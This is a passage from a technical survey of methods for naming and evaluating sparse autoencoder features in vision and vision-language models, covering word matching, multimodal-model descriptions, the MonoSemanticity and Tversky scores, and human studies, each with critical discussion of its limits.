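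## Naming features and counting them across datasets

Dictionaries have too many features for people to name by hand, though a person can name a pug feature within seconds by looking at the pictures that activate it. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with 131,072 features on LLaVA-NeXT. At one minute per feature, naming them all would take a person more than a year of full-time work. Without names, nobody can search a dictionary for a concept or understand a list of the features active on a picture.

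Researchers name features automatically by comparing a feature's direction with word vectors, or by showing a multimodal model the images that activate the feature most strongly and asking it what they have in common.

### Matching a direction to a word

If a dictionary describes the final vectors of a dual encoder, its directions lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, ran the 20,000 most frequent English words through CLIP's text encoder and gave each feature the word closest to its direction:

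$$\text{name}_k = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos(d_k, t_v),$$

where $t_v$ is the vector of word $v$. If only feature $k$ were active, the reconstruction would point along $d_k$ (ignoring the offset), so this is the word that CLIP itself would match to it. The method produced names such as "turquoise", "striped" and "asleep", the last for a feature active on sleeping animals of different species.

Naming a feature after the closest word in a vocabulary always produces a name, even if no word fits. Rao and colleagues found two features named "bridge" that responded to different kinds of bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the correct name. When they instead removed "bridge", the features were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with famous bridges of the matching kinds. People also judged names less accurate when the cosine similarity between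 the feature and the word was low.

Zaigrajew and colleagues accept a name for a feature only under three conditions. The cosine similarity between the feature and the word must exceed 0.42, the best word must score at least twice as high as the runner-up, and each feature may keep only one word. Their vocabulary, taken from SpLiCE, contains the most frequent single words in LAION-400M captions. The table shows how many features of the large CLIP model meet all three conditions.

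| SAE | 6,144 features | 12,288 features | 24,576 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weak penalty | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| TopK, trained with $k = 64$ | 238 | 232 | 238 |
| TopK, trained with $k = 256$ | 134 | 126 | 127 |
| Matryoshka, weighted towards sparsity | 140 | 132 | 121 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 125 | 128 | 98 |

The "over 120" concepts that Zaigrajew and colleagues report are about 2 per cent of their smallest dictionary. The other features may still be meaningful. The vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a clear blue feature would probably fail the second condition because the runner-up word means the same thing. The 0.42 threshold is also specific to their set-up. When they subtracted the SAE's offset from the word vectors, most similarities fell to around 0.1, although more than 95 per cent of words kept the same best feature.

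Because of the modality gap, even the right word may not be very close to a feature's direction. *Sparse CLIP* runs 98,619 words through the text encoder and names each feature after the words that activate it most, rather than comparing directions. This requires features that are active on both images and text, which that model is designed to have. An image-only feature in ordinary CLIP would get no name this way.

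### Asking a multimodal model

Like SpLiCE, word matching works only in a dual encoder's shared space. For LLaVA-NeXT, Zhang, Shen and colleagues used a larger model, LLaVA-OneVision 72B, to write the descriptions:

1. They ran 46,684 images through LLaVA-NeXT and averaged each feature's activation over the 576 patches of each image.
2. For each feature, they took the five images with the highest averages and blacked out everything except the most active patches.
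3. They asked the larger model what the visible parts had in common. It could also answer that it was unable to produce an explanation.

As a check, a smaller language model shortened each description to a phrase such as "train tracks", and a segmentation program outlined whatever matched the phrase in the image. The overlap between this outline and the feature's active region, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, averaged 0.20 across 5,000 features. It ranged from 0.10 for colours to 0.39 for materials. On randomly chosen images the overlap was 0.005, but this baseline is easy to beat because most features are inactive on most images and leave no region to overlap. Pairing each feature's images with another feature's description would have been a harder test. GPT-4o judged 89 per cent of a sample of descriptions correct, and human experts judged 75 per cent correct.

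All these checks reused the five images from which the model had written the description. They show whether a description fits those images, but not whether it would predict the feature's behaviour on new ones.

In July 2026, Liao and colleagues reported that models often fail to describe a feature when asked directly. For each feature in a Qwen2.5-VL dictionary, they asked Qwen3-VL-30B to name a concept common to the feature's masked images, and did the same for the text that activated it. The model summarised the images, the text or both for only 66.4 per cent of features at layer 5. One feature was active on pictures of Big Ben, but the model returned "no common characteristic" for the images.

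The remedy uses two models. A small vision-language model first describes each masked image separately, with the mask widened by one patch to give some context. A language model then summarises these descriptions. It summarised the Big Ben feature as "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire", and the share of features with a summary rose to 98.8 per cent. However, this figure counts every summary, correct or not. A program that wrote "objects" for every feature would reach 100 per cent. For a polysemantic feature, "no common characteristic" may also be the right answer.

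### Scoring a name by prediction

A good name should let someone who has never seen a feature predict where it will be active. Researchers first used this test to score descriptions of language-model neurons, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to images. Each image was cut into a 4 × 4 grid, and LLaVA-1.5 captioned every cell. A language model received the captions for five of a feature's ten most activating images, along with each cell's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and named the concept. It then received the name and the captions for ten other images (the remaining five top images and five random ones) and predicted the activation in each cell. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

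They tested three kinds of SAE on three image encoders and three datasets, which gives nine averages for each SAE.

| SAE | Features active per patch | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 |

Shuffling the captions lowered the score in one of the ReLU settings from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. Sixteen people did the same task for two features, "branches" and "water", and predicted less accurately than the language model. On the 14 test images where the feature was active, the people's and the model's scores correlated at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could be from 0.13 to 0.87.

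These scores are low, but the features may not be the cause. A caption can leave out the detail that activates a feature, and many of the names were generic. The ReLU and TopK dictionaries are also far denser than most in use, but density cannot fully explain the scores, since the ReLU SAEs scored better than the sparser TopK ones. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors accumulate from captions to name to prediction, and they suggest giving the images directly to a newer vision-language model.

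### How top examples mislead

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 images in a collection of 10 million. Its activation is around 8 on 100 of these images, all of poodles, and around 1 on the other 9,900, which show woolly carpets. The top five images are all of poodles, so any method that starts from the top images will name the feature "poodle".

The prediction test would not reveal the mistake. The five top images held back for the test also show poodles, and the five random images almost certainly do not activate the feature. The label "poodle" therefore predicts all ten correctly and scores close to 1, although only 1 per cent of the images that activate the feature show a poodle.

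*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better procedure for text features. It sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate the feature, with a separate bin for documents that do not activate it. A language model writes the description from ten documents spread across the bins, then predicts which bin each of 50 documents came from. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins. In the poodle example, most of the bins would contain only carpets, so the name "poodle" would score badly. The same procedure should work for images.

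Strong activations can mislead as well. Liao and colleagues show three images that activate a rice feature, and the strongest activation falls on a shelf whose colour resembles rice. To avoid such cases, they choose examples by multiplying the average activation by how well the active patches match a single region of the image. This gives the model that describes the feature clearer examples, but discards evidence that the feature responds to more than one thing.

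### ConceptScope: which features go with a class

With named features, a researcher can measure what a dataset contains without anyone labelling it. About 75 per cent of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles show them on a beach and 15 per cent show them underwater, so a classifier trained on these photographs may learn to recognise sand rather than turtles. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses an SAE to find such associations automatically.

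The SAE has 32,768 features and takes as input the patch and class tokens from the second-to-last layer of the large CLIP model. Filtering removes features whose activation never exceeds 0.5 on ImageNet, because these had no clear meaning, and features that are active too often. This leaves 3,103, less than a tenth of the dictionary. GPT-4o named each one from the five images that activated it most, with the inactive parts masked, for about $7 in total.

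For each class, ConceptScope then sorts the features into three groups. Target features are needed to recognise the class, such as a turtle's shell. Context features are everything else, and bias features are the context features that are unusually strong in that class. To find the targets, the program covers up the region where a feature is active, then covers up everything else. Let $s(x)$ be the CLIP similarity between the whole image and the class name, $s(x_{-k})$ the similarity with the region of feature $k$ covered, and $s(x_k)$ the similarity with only that region visible. The alignment score is

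$$A_k = \frac12\left(\operatorname{avg}\frac{s(x)}{s(x_{-k})} + \operatorname{avg}\frac{s(x_k)}{s(x)}\right),$$

averaged over 128 images of the class. In one image of a freight car, covering the region of the "freight train" feature lowers the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only that region raises it to 0.27. The two ratios are 1.25 and 1.08, so the score is about 1.17. Covering the railway tracks changes almost nothing, and showing only the tracks lowers the similarity, so tracks are context.

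A feature counts as a target if its score is high compared with the class's other strong features. A context feature counts as a bias if its average activation over the class is more than one standard deviation above the average for context features. This sorting does not use the features' names, so a wrong name would mislead readers without changing the results.

Choi and Lim tested the method on datasets with known biases, such as Waterbirds, where the type of bird is correlated with the background. For each bias, they retrieved the ten test images that most strongly activated the corresponding features and counted how many showed the bias. All ten showed it on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of faces. On NICO++, which contains images of objects in varied surroundings, 73 to 74 per cent showed it, compared with 60 to 67 per cent for the best earlier method, which requires training a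 classifier and studying its mistakes.

They also checked whether single features can detect labelled concepts on six datasets covering objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. The average F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a method that searches for the concept in captions generated by LLaVA-NeXT. The comparison favours the SAE, because they used labelled images to choose each feature and set its threshold, but not to tune the caption method.

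In datasets without known biases, ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias features per class. It found that mannequins were associated with necklaces and bridegrooms with East Asian settings in ImageNet, and ice rinks with New York City in the scene collection SUN397. Such associations seem to affect classifiers, since accuracy across 34 models trained on ImageNet was lower on test images with strong target features but weak bias features than on images where both were strong.

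The figure of 2.45 depends heavily on the definition of bias. Some features will exceed the average by a standard deviation in almost any class, even in a balanced dataset. The threshold also compares a feature only with other features in the same class. If grass were equally common in every class, it could count as a bias in all of them, although it would not help a classifier tell them apart. Dividing a feature's average activation in the class by its average over the whole dataset would come closer to measuring a spurious association.

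CLIP's own biases could affect the sorting. Choi and Lim pasted 100 albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds, and CLIP matched the ocean versions more closely to the word "albatross" (0.281 against 0.252 for the forest versions). But the ocean feature's alignment score stayed well below the seabird feature's on both backgrounds, so ConceptScope correctly classified the ocean feature as context.

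### Real and generated images

The same kind of count can compare two sets of images. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for concepts that image generators produce too rarely or too often. They took 10,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-5B and had four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) draw a picture for each caption. An SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 then processed both the real and the generated images. For each feature they define

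$$\delta_k = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[z_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[z_k]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally active in both sets. They call a feature suppressed if $\delta_k$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if $\delta_k$ is above 0.9.

All four generators suppressed concepts more than they exaggerated them. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white areas of documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees, wood textures and dark shadows under animals. Only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. The values for the two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated at 0.82, but their correlations with PixArt and Kandinsky were only 0.41 and 0.46, which means many blind spots are specific to one model. Bohacek and colleagues found their examples in an interactive tool that ranks the features and shows typical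 images for each. Counting first, then naming only the most extreme features, takes much less work than naming all 32,000.

The generators are now old, so current ones may not have the same blind spots. The measurement is also flawed, because a generator receives only the caption, and web captions leave out much of what is in a picture. If a photograph of a garden has the caption "lovely morning", a generated version without a bird feeder doesn't show that the model cannot draw one. Counting a feature only where the caption mentions the concept would separate failures of the generator from omissions in the caption.

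The threshold for suppression is another difficulty. For $\delta_k$ to fall below 0.1, the average activation has to drop by more than $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Activations cannot be negative, so a feature whose average on real images is below 2.2 can never count as suppressed, even if it vanishes from the generated ones. This would exclude most rare concepts, yet Bohacek and colleagues report that rare features differ most between real and generated images. They may have rescaled the activations before applying the formula. Chance could also explain part of that result, since a concept found in one image per thousand appears in only about ten of the 10,000 real images. Comparing two sets of real images would show how much rare features vary by chance.

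### What an audit of a web collection would take

Both studies used far less data than vision-language models learn from. The 10,000 pairs are about 0.0002 per cent of LAION-5B. Counting features over all 5.53 billion pairs of its replacement, Re-LAION-5B, still looks feasible. A graphics card that processed 1,000 images per second would take 64 days, and the work is easy to divide among many cards. Storing 32 active features per image at four bytes each would take about 0.7 terabytes. At ConceptScope's price per name, naming a million features would cost about $2,300. Because Re-LAION-5B has no class labels, an audit would have to count how often each feature occurs with each word in the captions.

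The dictionary would also need much broader training data than ImageNet. Rao and colleagues suggest training a dictionary of hundreds of thousands or millions of features on as many images as CLIP was trained on.

Accuracy is the harder problem. Suppose a concept appears in one image per million, and its feature is also active by mistake on one image in 10,000. In Re-LAION-5B, the feature would be active on about 5,500 images that contain the concept and 553,000 that don't. If the correct images had the highest activations, the top examples would all look right even though the count was about a hundred times too high.

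Sorting images into bins by activation, as for scoring names, would allow a correction. If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ images, and people find the concept in a share $q_b$ of a random sample from it, the estimated number of images with the concept is

$$\hat n = \sum_b n_b\, q_b.$$

The sum has to include the bin of images where the feature is inactive, because the feature will miss some examples. This bin makes rare concepts very hard to count. If people checked 1,000 of its images and found no examples, the rest could still contain more than 16 million. Checking the images in this bin whose captions mention the concept would find some of the missed examples, but not those whose captions omit it too.

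## Measuring whether a feature responds to one thing

Having people check a sample of images from every activation bin is too slow for a whole dictionary. The MonoSemanticity score is automatic and needs neither names nor labels. It measures the similarity among the images that activate a feature. A feature that responds only to parrots should score high, and one that responds to cellphones and rulers should score low.

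### How the score works

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduced the score. For one feature and a set of test images, the calculation has four steps:

1. A second image encoder, usually DINOv2, computes a vector for every image. The cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$ is $s_{nm}$.
2. The program rescales the feature's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled activation on image $n$ is $\tilde a_n$.
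3. Each pair of images gets the weight $\tilde a_n \tilde a_m$, which is large only if both images activate the feature strongly.
4. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 on four images, and the first two images have a similarity of 0.8. That pair has a weight of 0.5 and the other five pairs have a weight of 0, so the score is $0.5 \times 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8$.

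An early version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gave a different formula, which divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. In the example, it gives $0.4/6 \approx 0.07$. With that formula, a feature could score close to 1 only if nearly every test image activated it at full strength, so the formula cannot have produced the scores of 1.00 in the same paper. The published version uses the weighted average. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the weighted average and gives a much faster way to compute it.

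The 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set form 1.25 billion pairs. If $h_n$ is the second encoder's vector for image $n$, scaled to length one, then

$$\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, h_n \cdot h_m = \frac12\left(\Big\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n h_n \Big\rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2\right).$$

The total weight simplifies in the same way, so a single pass over the images is enough. For 65,536 images, this cuts the time on one graphics card from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

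### Scores by layer and width

The table gives scores for Matryoshka SAEs, which use nested dictionaries, on the large CLIP model with about 20 active features per image. Each cell gives the average score over all features, then the best feature's score. "No SAE" means the original coordinates of CLIP's vectors.

| Layer | No SAE | Equal width | 4 times wider | 64 times wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
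| 11 | 0.01; 0.01 | 0.05; 0.84 | 0.05; 0.95 | 0.03; 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.01; 0.01 | 0.09; 0.86 | 0.11; 0.93 | 0.06; 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.01; 0.01 | 0.17; 0.83 | 0.23; 0.87 | 0.18; 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.01; 0.01 | 0.17; 0.82 | 0.22; 0.89 | 0.12; 1.00 |
| Final output | 0.01; 0.01 | 0.16; 0.82 | 0.23; 0.89 | 0.13; 1.00 |

Plain BatchTopK SAEs of equal width had lower best scores, from 0.57 to 0.73, but also reached 1.00 at 64 times that width. Matryoshka SAEs of equal width gave similar results on three other image encoders, with best scores of 0.59 for AIMv2, 0.79 for the image-only WebSSL and 0.83 for SigLIP.

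The best feature's score is a poor guide to the rest of the dictionary, since no average in the table is above 0.23. At CLIP's final output, scores across all features rise until the dictionary is four times as wide as the output, then fall, ending below those of the equal-width dictionary. The number of features above any given score keeps growing, however, so a wider dictionary has more high-scoring features but even more low-scoring ones.

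The perfect scores probably come from features that are active on very few images. With 65,536 features and about 20 active per image, the average feature is active on only about 15 of the 50,000 validation images, and some must be active on just two. Such a feature's score is the similarity of a single pair, so two near-identical photographs are enough for a 1.00. The lowest scores support this explanation. At 64 times the width, they fall to between −0.10 and −0.14, whereas an average over many unrelated pairs would be about 0.01. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give a score of 0 to features active on fewer than two images, because there is no pair to average. This rule also lowers the average score of a wide dictionary.

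### A low bar for the original coordinates

About 90 per cent of the features in the equal-width dictionary for CLIP's final output score higher than the original coordinates. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they are not the hidden MLP units that some researchers now argue are interpretable.

The rescaling step also puts the coordinates at a disadvantage. A coordinate can be positive or negative, so a typical value near zero becomes a weight of around 0.5. Suppose one coordinate has a rescaled value of 1 on 100 photographs of parrots and 0.5 on the other 49,900 images. The parrot pairs then make up less than 0.002 per cent of the total weight, so the score is close to the average similarity of random images, even though a person looking at the top images would see only parrots.

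The reported scores fit this pattern. The coordinates average 0.0135 at every layer and barely differ from one another. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of satellite data, similarly found that raw coordinates score no higher than a feature that is equally active everywhere. It also found that dictionaries with an untrained decoder close 83 to 87 per cent of the gap between that score and the score of trained dictionaries. Setting a coordinate's negative values to zero before rescaling would make the comparison fairer.

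### Agreement with human judgement

The paper that proposed the score checks it against human perception in a study with 71 people on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. In each of 1,000 questions, participants saw two grids of images and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Each grid contained the 16 ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated one feature or one original coordinate. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used.

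People chose the higher-scoring set in 82.8 per cent of cases. Agreement rose from 56.6 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The early version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reported 79.0 per cent overall, with a range from 55.7 to 93.5. Agreement was similar with CLIP instead of DINOv2 as the second encoder, at 55 per cent for the closest pairs and 93 to 96 per cent for pairs at least 0.2 apart.

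The overall figure gives equal weight to every size of difference between 0 and 0.9. Most features have low scores, so two features picked at random from the same dictionary will often have similar scores, and for such pairs the score predicts people's choices only slightly better than chance.

The study also covers only the strongest activations. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a CLIP feature whose top images are of polar bears and ice, while its weaker activations include sports and food. The score does take weaker activations into account, but it could still be high for a feature that responds to two things. The invented feature in the previous section was strongly active on 100 poodles and weakly active on 9,900 carpets. Pairs of carpets would carry about 86 per cent of the weight, so the score would mostly measure how alike the carpets are.

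### Similar images and single concepts

Suppose a feature is equally active on 50 images of koalas and 50 of hockey players. If two images have a similarity of 0.9 when they come from the same group and 0 when they don't, the feature scores about 0.45, nearly twice the highest average in the table, even though it mixes two concepts. A feature for the colour red responds to one thing, but it would score close to 0.01 if the second encoder placed red cars, apples and dresses no closer together than random images.

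Results on species photographs point to the same bias. In the nested dictionary whose groups roughly matched the biological classification, the average score rose from 0.06 in the first and smallest group to 0.24 in the last, and the highest score rose from 0.11 to 0.76. A feature for all plants would be meaningful, but it would score lower than a feature for one family of plants because its photographs vary more.

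This bias could also explain why scores are low in CLIP's early layers. Lim and colleagues found that features there respond mainly to colours, textures and positions, while features in later layers respond mainly to objects and scenes. DINOv2 may not rate two pictures as similar just because they share a texture. A low score therefore does not prove that a feature is polysemantic.

The choice of second encoder also changes the scale. With DINOv2, CLIP's original coordinates, which serve as the baseline, average 0.0135, and the features of the four-times-wider Matryoshka dictionary at the final output average 0.23. With a smaller CLIP model as the second encoder, the averages are 0.48 and 0.62. A raw score of 0.5 would therefore be far above the baseline with DINOv2 but barely above it with the smaller CLIP model. Most of this difference disappears when the scores are measured relative to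 the baseline. The features cover 22 per cent of the distance from the baseline to 1 with DINOv2, and 27 per cent with the smaller CLIP model. Chiaburu and colleagues, who also computed the score for their SAEs, note that its inventors used a different encoder from the one under study. This avoids using a model to evaluate its own features, but the result still depends on how the second encoder represents similarity.

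### Training for a high score

Because the fast version of the score has a gradient, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues could also use it in training. Their MonoLoss adds

$$\lambda\,\big(1 - \text{average MS of the features active in the batch}\big)$$

to the SAE's usual loss. They tested it with four sparsity rules, three encoders and two datasets, and the average score rose in 23 of the 24 settings. For a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP, it went from 0.36 to 0.51 on the Open Images dataset, while explained variance fell only from 78.6 to 78.1 per cent.

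A higher score is weak evidence of better features when training directly optimizes that score, so the researchers also measured class purity, the share of images activating a feature that belong to the most common ImageNet class among them. Purity rose in all 12 combinations of encoder and sparsity rule. With BatchTopK, it rose from 0.14 to 0.46 on CLIP, from 0.23 to 0.33 on SigLIP 2, and from 0.15 to 0.72 on a vision transformer trained with class labels.

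However, purity shares some of the score's bias toward narrow features. A feature for one breed of dog has higher purity than a feature for all dogs, and a feature active on a single image has perfect purity. Part of the gain may therefore come from making features narrower. In an image classifier fine-tuned with the same loss, one example neuron was active on only 73 images, compared with 2,837 for the neuron of the same rank in the ordinary classifier.

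### A score without a second encoder

In July 2026, Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, proposed to compare images by the SAE features they activate. Let $B_n$ be the set of features that are active on image $n$, counting a feature only if its activation exceeds its own average over the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of features they share, divided by the number active on at least one of them:

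$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}.$$

The Tversky score of feature $k$, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose model of similarity it follows, is the average of this similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which $k$ is active. If one image activates features for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three of five distinct features, so their similarity is 0.6. A wing feature should score well because wings tend to appear with beaks and feathers, whereas a feature that mixes unrelated concepts should appear with a wider range of other features.

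Filus and Pokuciński compared the MonoSemanticity and Tversky scores on SAEs for DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, another vision-language model. The average similarity of two random images was 0.07 in DINOv3's space, 0.33 in BLIP2's and 0.52 in CLIP's. MonoSemanticity scores depended strongly on the second encoder, and were lowest with DINOv3, higher with BLIP2 and highest with CLIP. When each model served as the second encoder for its own SAEs, CLIP's SAEs always scored highest. The gaps between the three models were much smaller with the Tversky score. Across features, the two scores correlated above 0.75 in 16 of 18 DINOv3 dictionaries, while the correlation for CLIP dictionaries ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

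They also tested whether the scores predict how much deleting features lowers classification accuracy. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's activations, set the features with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measured the drop in accuracy on that class. The table gives the correlation between a dictionary's average score and this drop, across 18 dictionaries per model.

| Model | One feature deleted: Tversky; MonoSemanticity | Four features deleted: Tversky; MonoSemanticity |
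|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84; 0.88 | 0.88; 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.78; 0.72 | 0.86; 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72; 0.82 | 0.62; 0.75 |

The Tversky score predicts the drop better for CLIP and slightly worse for the other two. But the 18 dictionaries differ in sparsity, which may explain much of the correlation. A sparser dictionary puts more of a class's information into each active feature, so deleting one causes a larger drop. It also gets a higher Tversky score almost automatically, because any two images in the average share at least feature $k$. If every image has 10 active features and two images share only $k$, their similarity is $1/19 \approx 0.05$. With 64 active features, it is $1/127 \approx 0.008$. Comparing dictionaries of equal sparsity would remove this effect.

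The Tversky score doesn't solve the problem with general concepts either. A feature for red is active on cars, apples and dresses, which otherwise activate different features, so it scores low again. Features that always activate together raise one another's scores even if they are meaningless. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for this by measuring how much the original model's vectors vary across the images that activate a feature.

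### Asking people to locate and describe features

Neither score tests whether a person can understand a feature. Human studies do, but their results depend on the design of the task. In a common design, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. They can often answer by elimination. For example, if the weak examples all show corn, they can rule out the new image that shows corn.

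Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 classifier and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. An earlier study had ranked ResNet-50 as more interpretable, with 83 per cent against 80, but the transformer scores higher relative to these baselines.

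Models used in place of people could also answer by elimination. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra predicts which of two images activates a feature more, with 5,000 pairs for each dataset and encoder. Some of the explanations it receives include the least activating images. The test also leaves out dense, dead and almost dead features, along with those more active on backgrounds, so it covers only the more promising part of a dictionary.

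Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong option. They trained TopK SAEs on the patch tokens of six vision transformers, with 38 active features per patch and ten times as many dictionary features as token dimensions. For each model, they selected the three features that contributed most to classifying each of 559 varied ImageNet photographs. Participants saw a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it is active in those photographs. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

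A click's score depends on $p$, the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and on $p_\mu$, the share with a value below the heatmap's average:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,p/p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\ 0.5 + 0.5\,(p - p_\mu)/(1 - p_\mu) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If 70 per cent of a heatmap's pixels are below average and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 91 per cent of all pixels, the click scores 0.85. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.40 in this example. Random clicks score lowest on heatmaps with one small bright area, where $p_\mu$ is high. This puts models with very local features at a disadvantage, but they still did best.

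The descriptions were scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the most active parts of the nine photographs. Unrelated pairs score 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table shows the results, with click scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
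|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The base supervised model, which learned from class labels, beats all four newer models of the same size on clicks, plausibility and agreement. SigLIP's dictionary explains 90 per cent of the variance and the base supervised model's only 72, so poor reconstruction does not explain the gap. The choice of features may explain part of it, because the chosen features all matter for telling ImageNet classes apart, which is close to what the supervised models learned to do.

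People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask only for an opinion, such as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), in which 16 students were asked whether features were interpretable and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No".

### Capability and interpretability

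Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's capability does not predict how interpretable its features are. Across the six models, the three interpretability measures had correlations of −0.48 to −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 to −0.77 with performance at dividing images into labelled regions, and close to zero with performance at grouping patches that belong to the same object. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

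With only six models, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. The more capable models were not more interpretable, but the negative correlations may reflect a trade-off.

Two other properties did correlate with interpretability. One is locality, the degree to which a feature's activity concentrates in a small part of the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with click scores and 0.99 with plausibility. The other is how well the model matches people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset of these judgements, the correlations were about 0.85. Matching people on fine visual differences showed no clear relationship with interpretability. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher on clicks than DINOv2, so a capable model's features need not be as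 hard to locate as DINOv2's.

The human results also differ from the MonoSemanticity scores. With CLIP as the second encoder, features from four-times-wider Matryoshka dictionaries average 0.62 for the last layers of both CLIP and SigLIP, yet people located CLIP's features much better than SigLIP's. The SAEs in the two studies differ in design and in the tokens they use, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Computing the MonoSemanticity score for the roughly 5,900 features that Colin and colleagues tested would show how well the score predicts whether people can locate and describe a feature.

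## Testing features against labelled concepts and untrained dictionaries

A dictionary can reconstruct vectors well without containing the concepts that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial vectors whose true features were known. Each 100-dimensional vector was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. The BatchTopK SAE had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only three of the 3,200, whereas a TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, as some concepts are in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE found 43 per cent of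 the directions and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

A test with 20 features in 100 dimensions is hard, because they interfere about three times as strongly as 20 features in CLIP's 1,024 dimensions. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, and the result depended on the number of true features. With 3,072 true features, the directions in a TopK dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288, the average fell to 0.18, yet the SAE still explained 40 per cent of the variance.

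Coherent top images are weak evidence too. An image encoder places similar pictures close together, so they get similar scores even along a random direction, and the highest-scoring pictures may look alike. Korznikov and colleagues compared Prisma's SAEs for four layers of CLIP with randomly initialised copies, relying only on visual inspection of images from several levels of each feature's activation. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 showed a clearer concept, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random copies was not always sharp.

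### What random features can match

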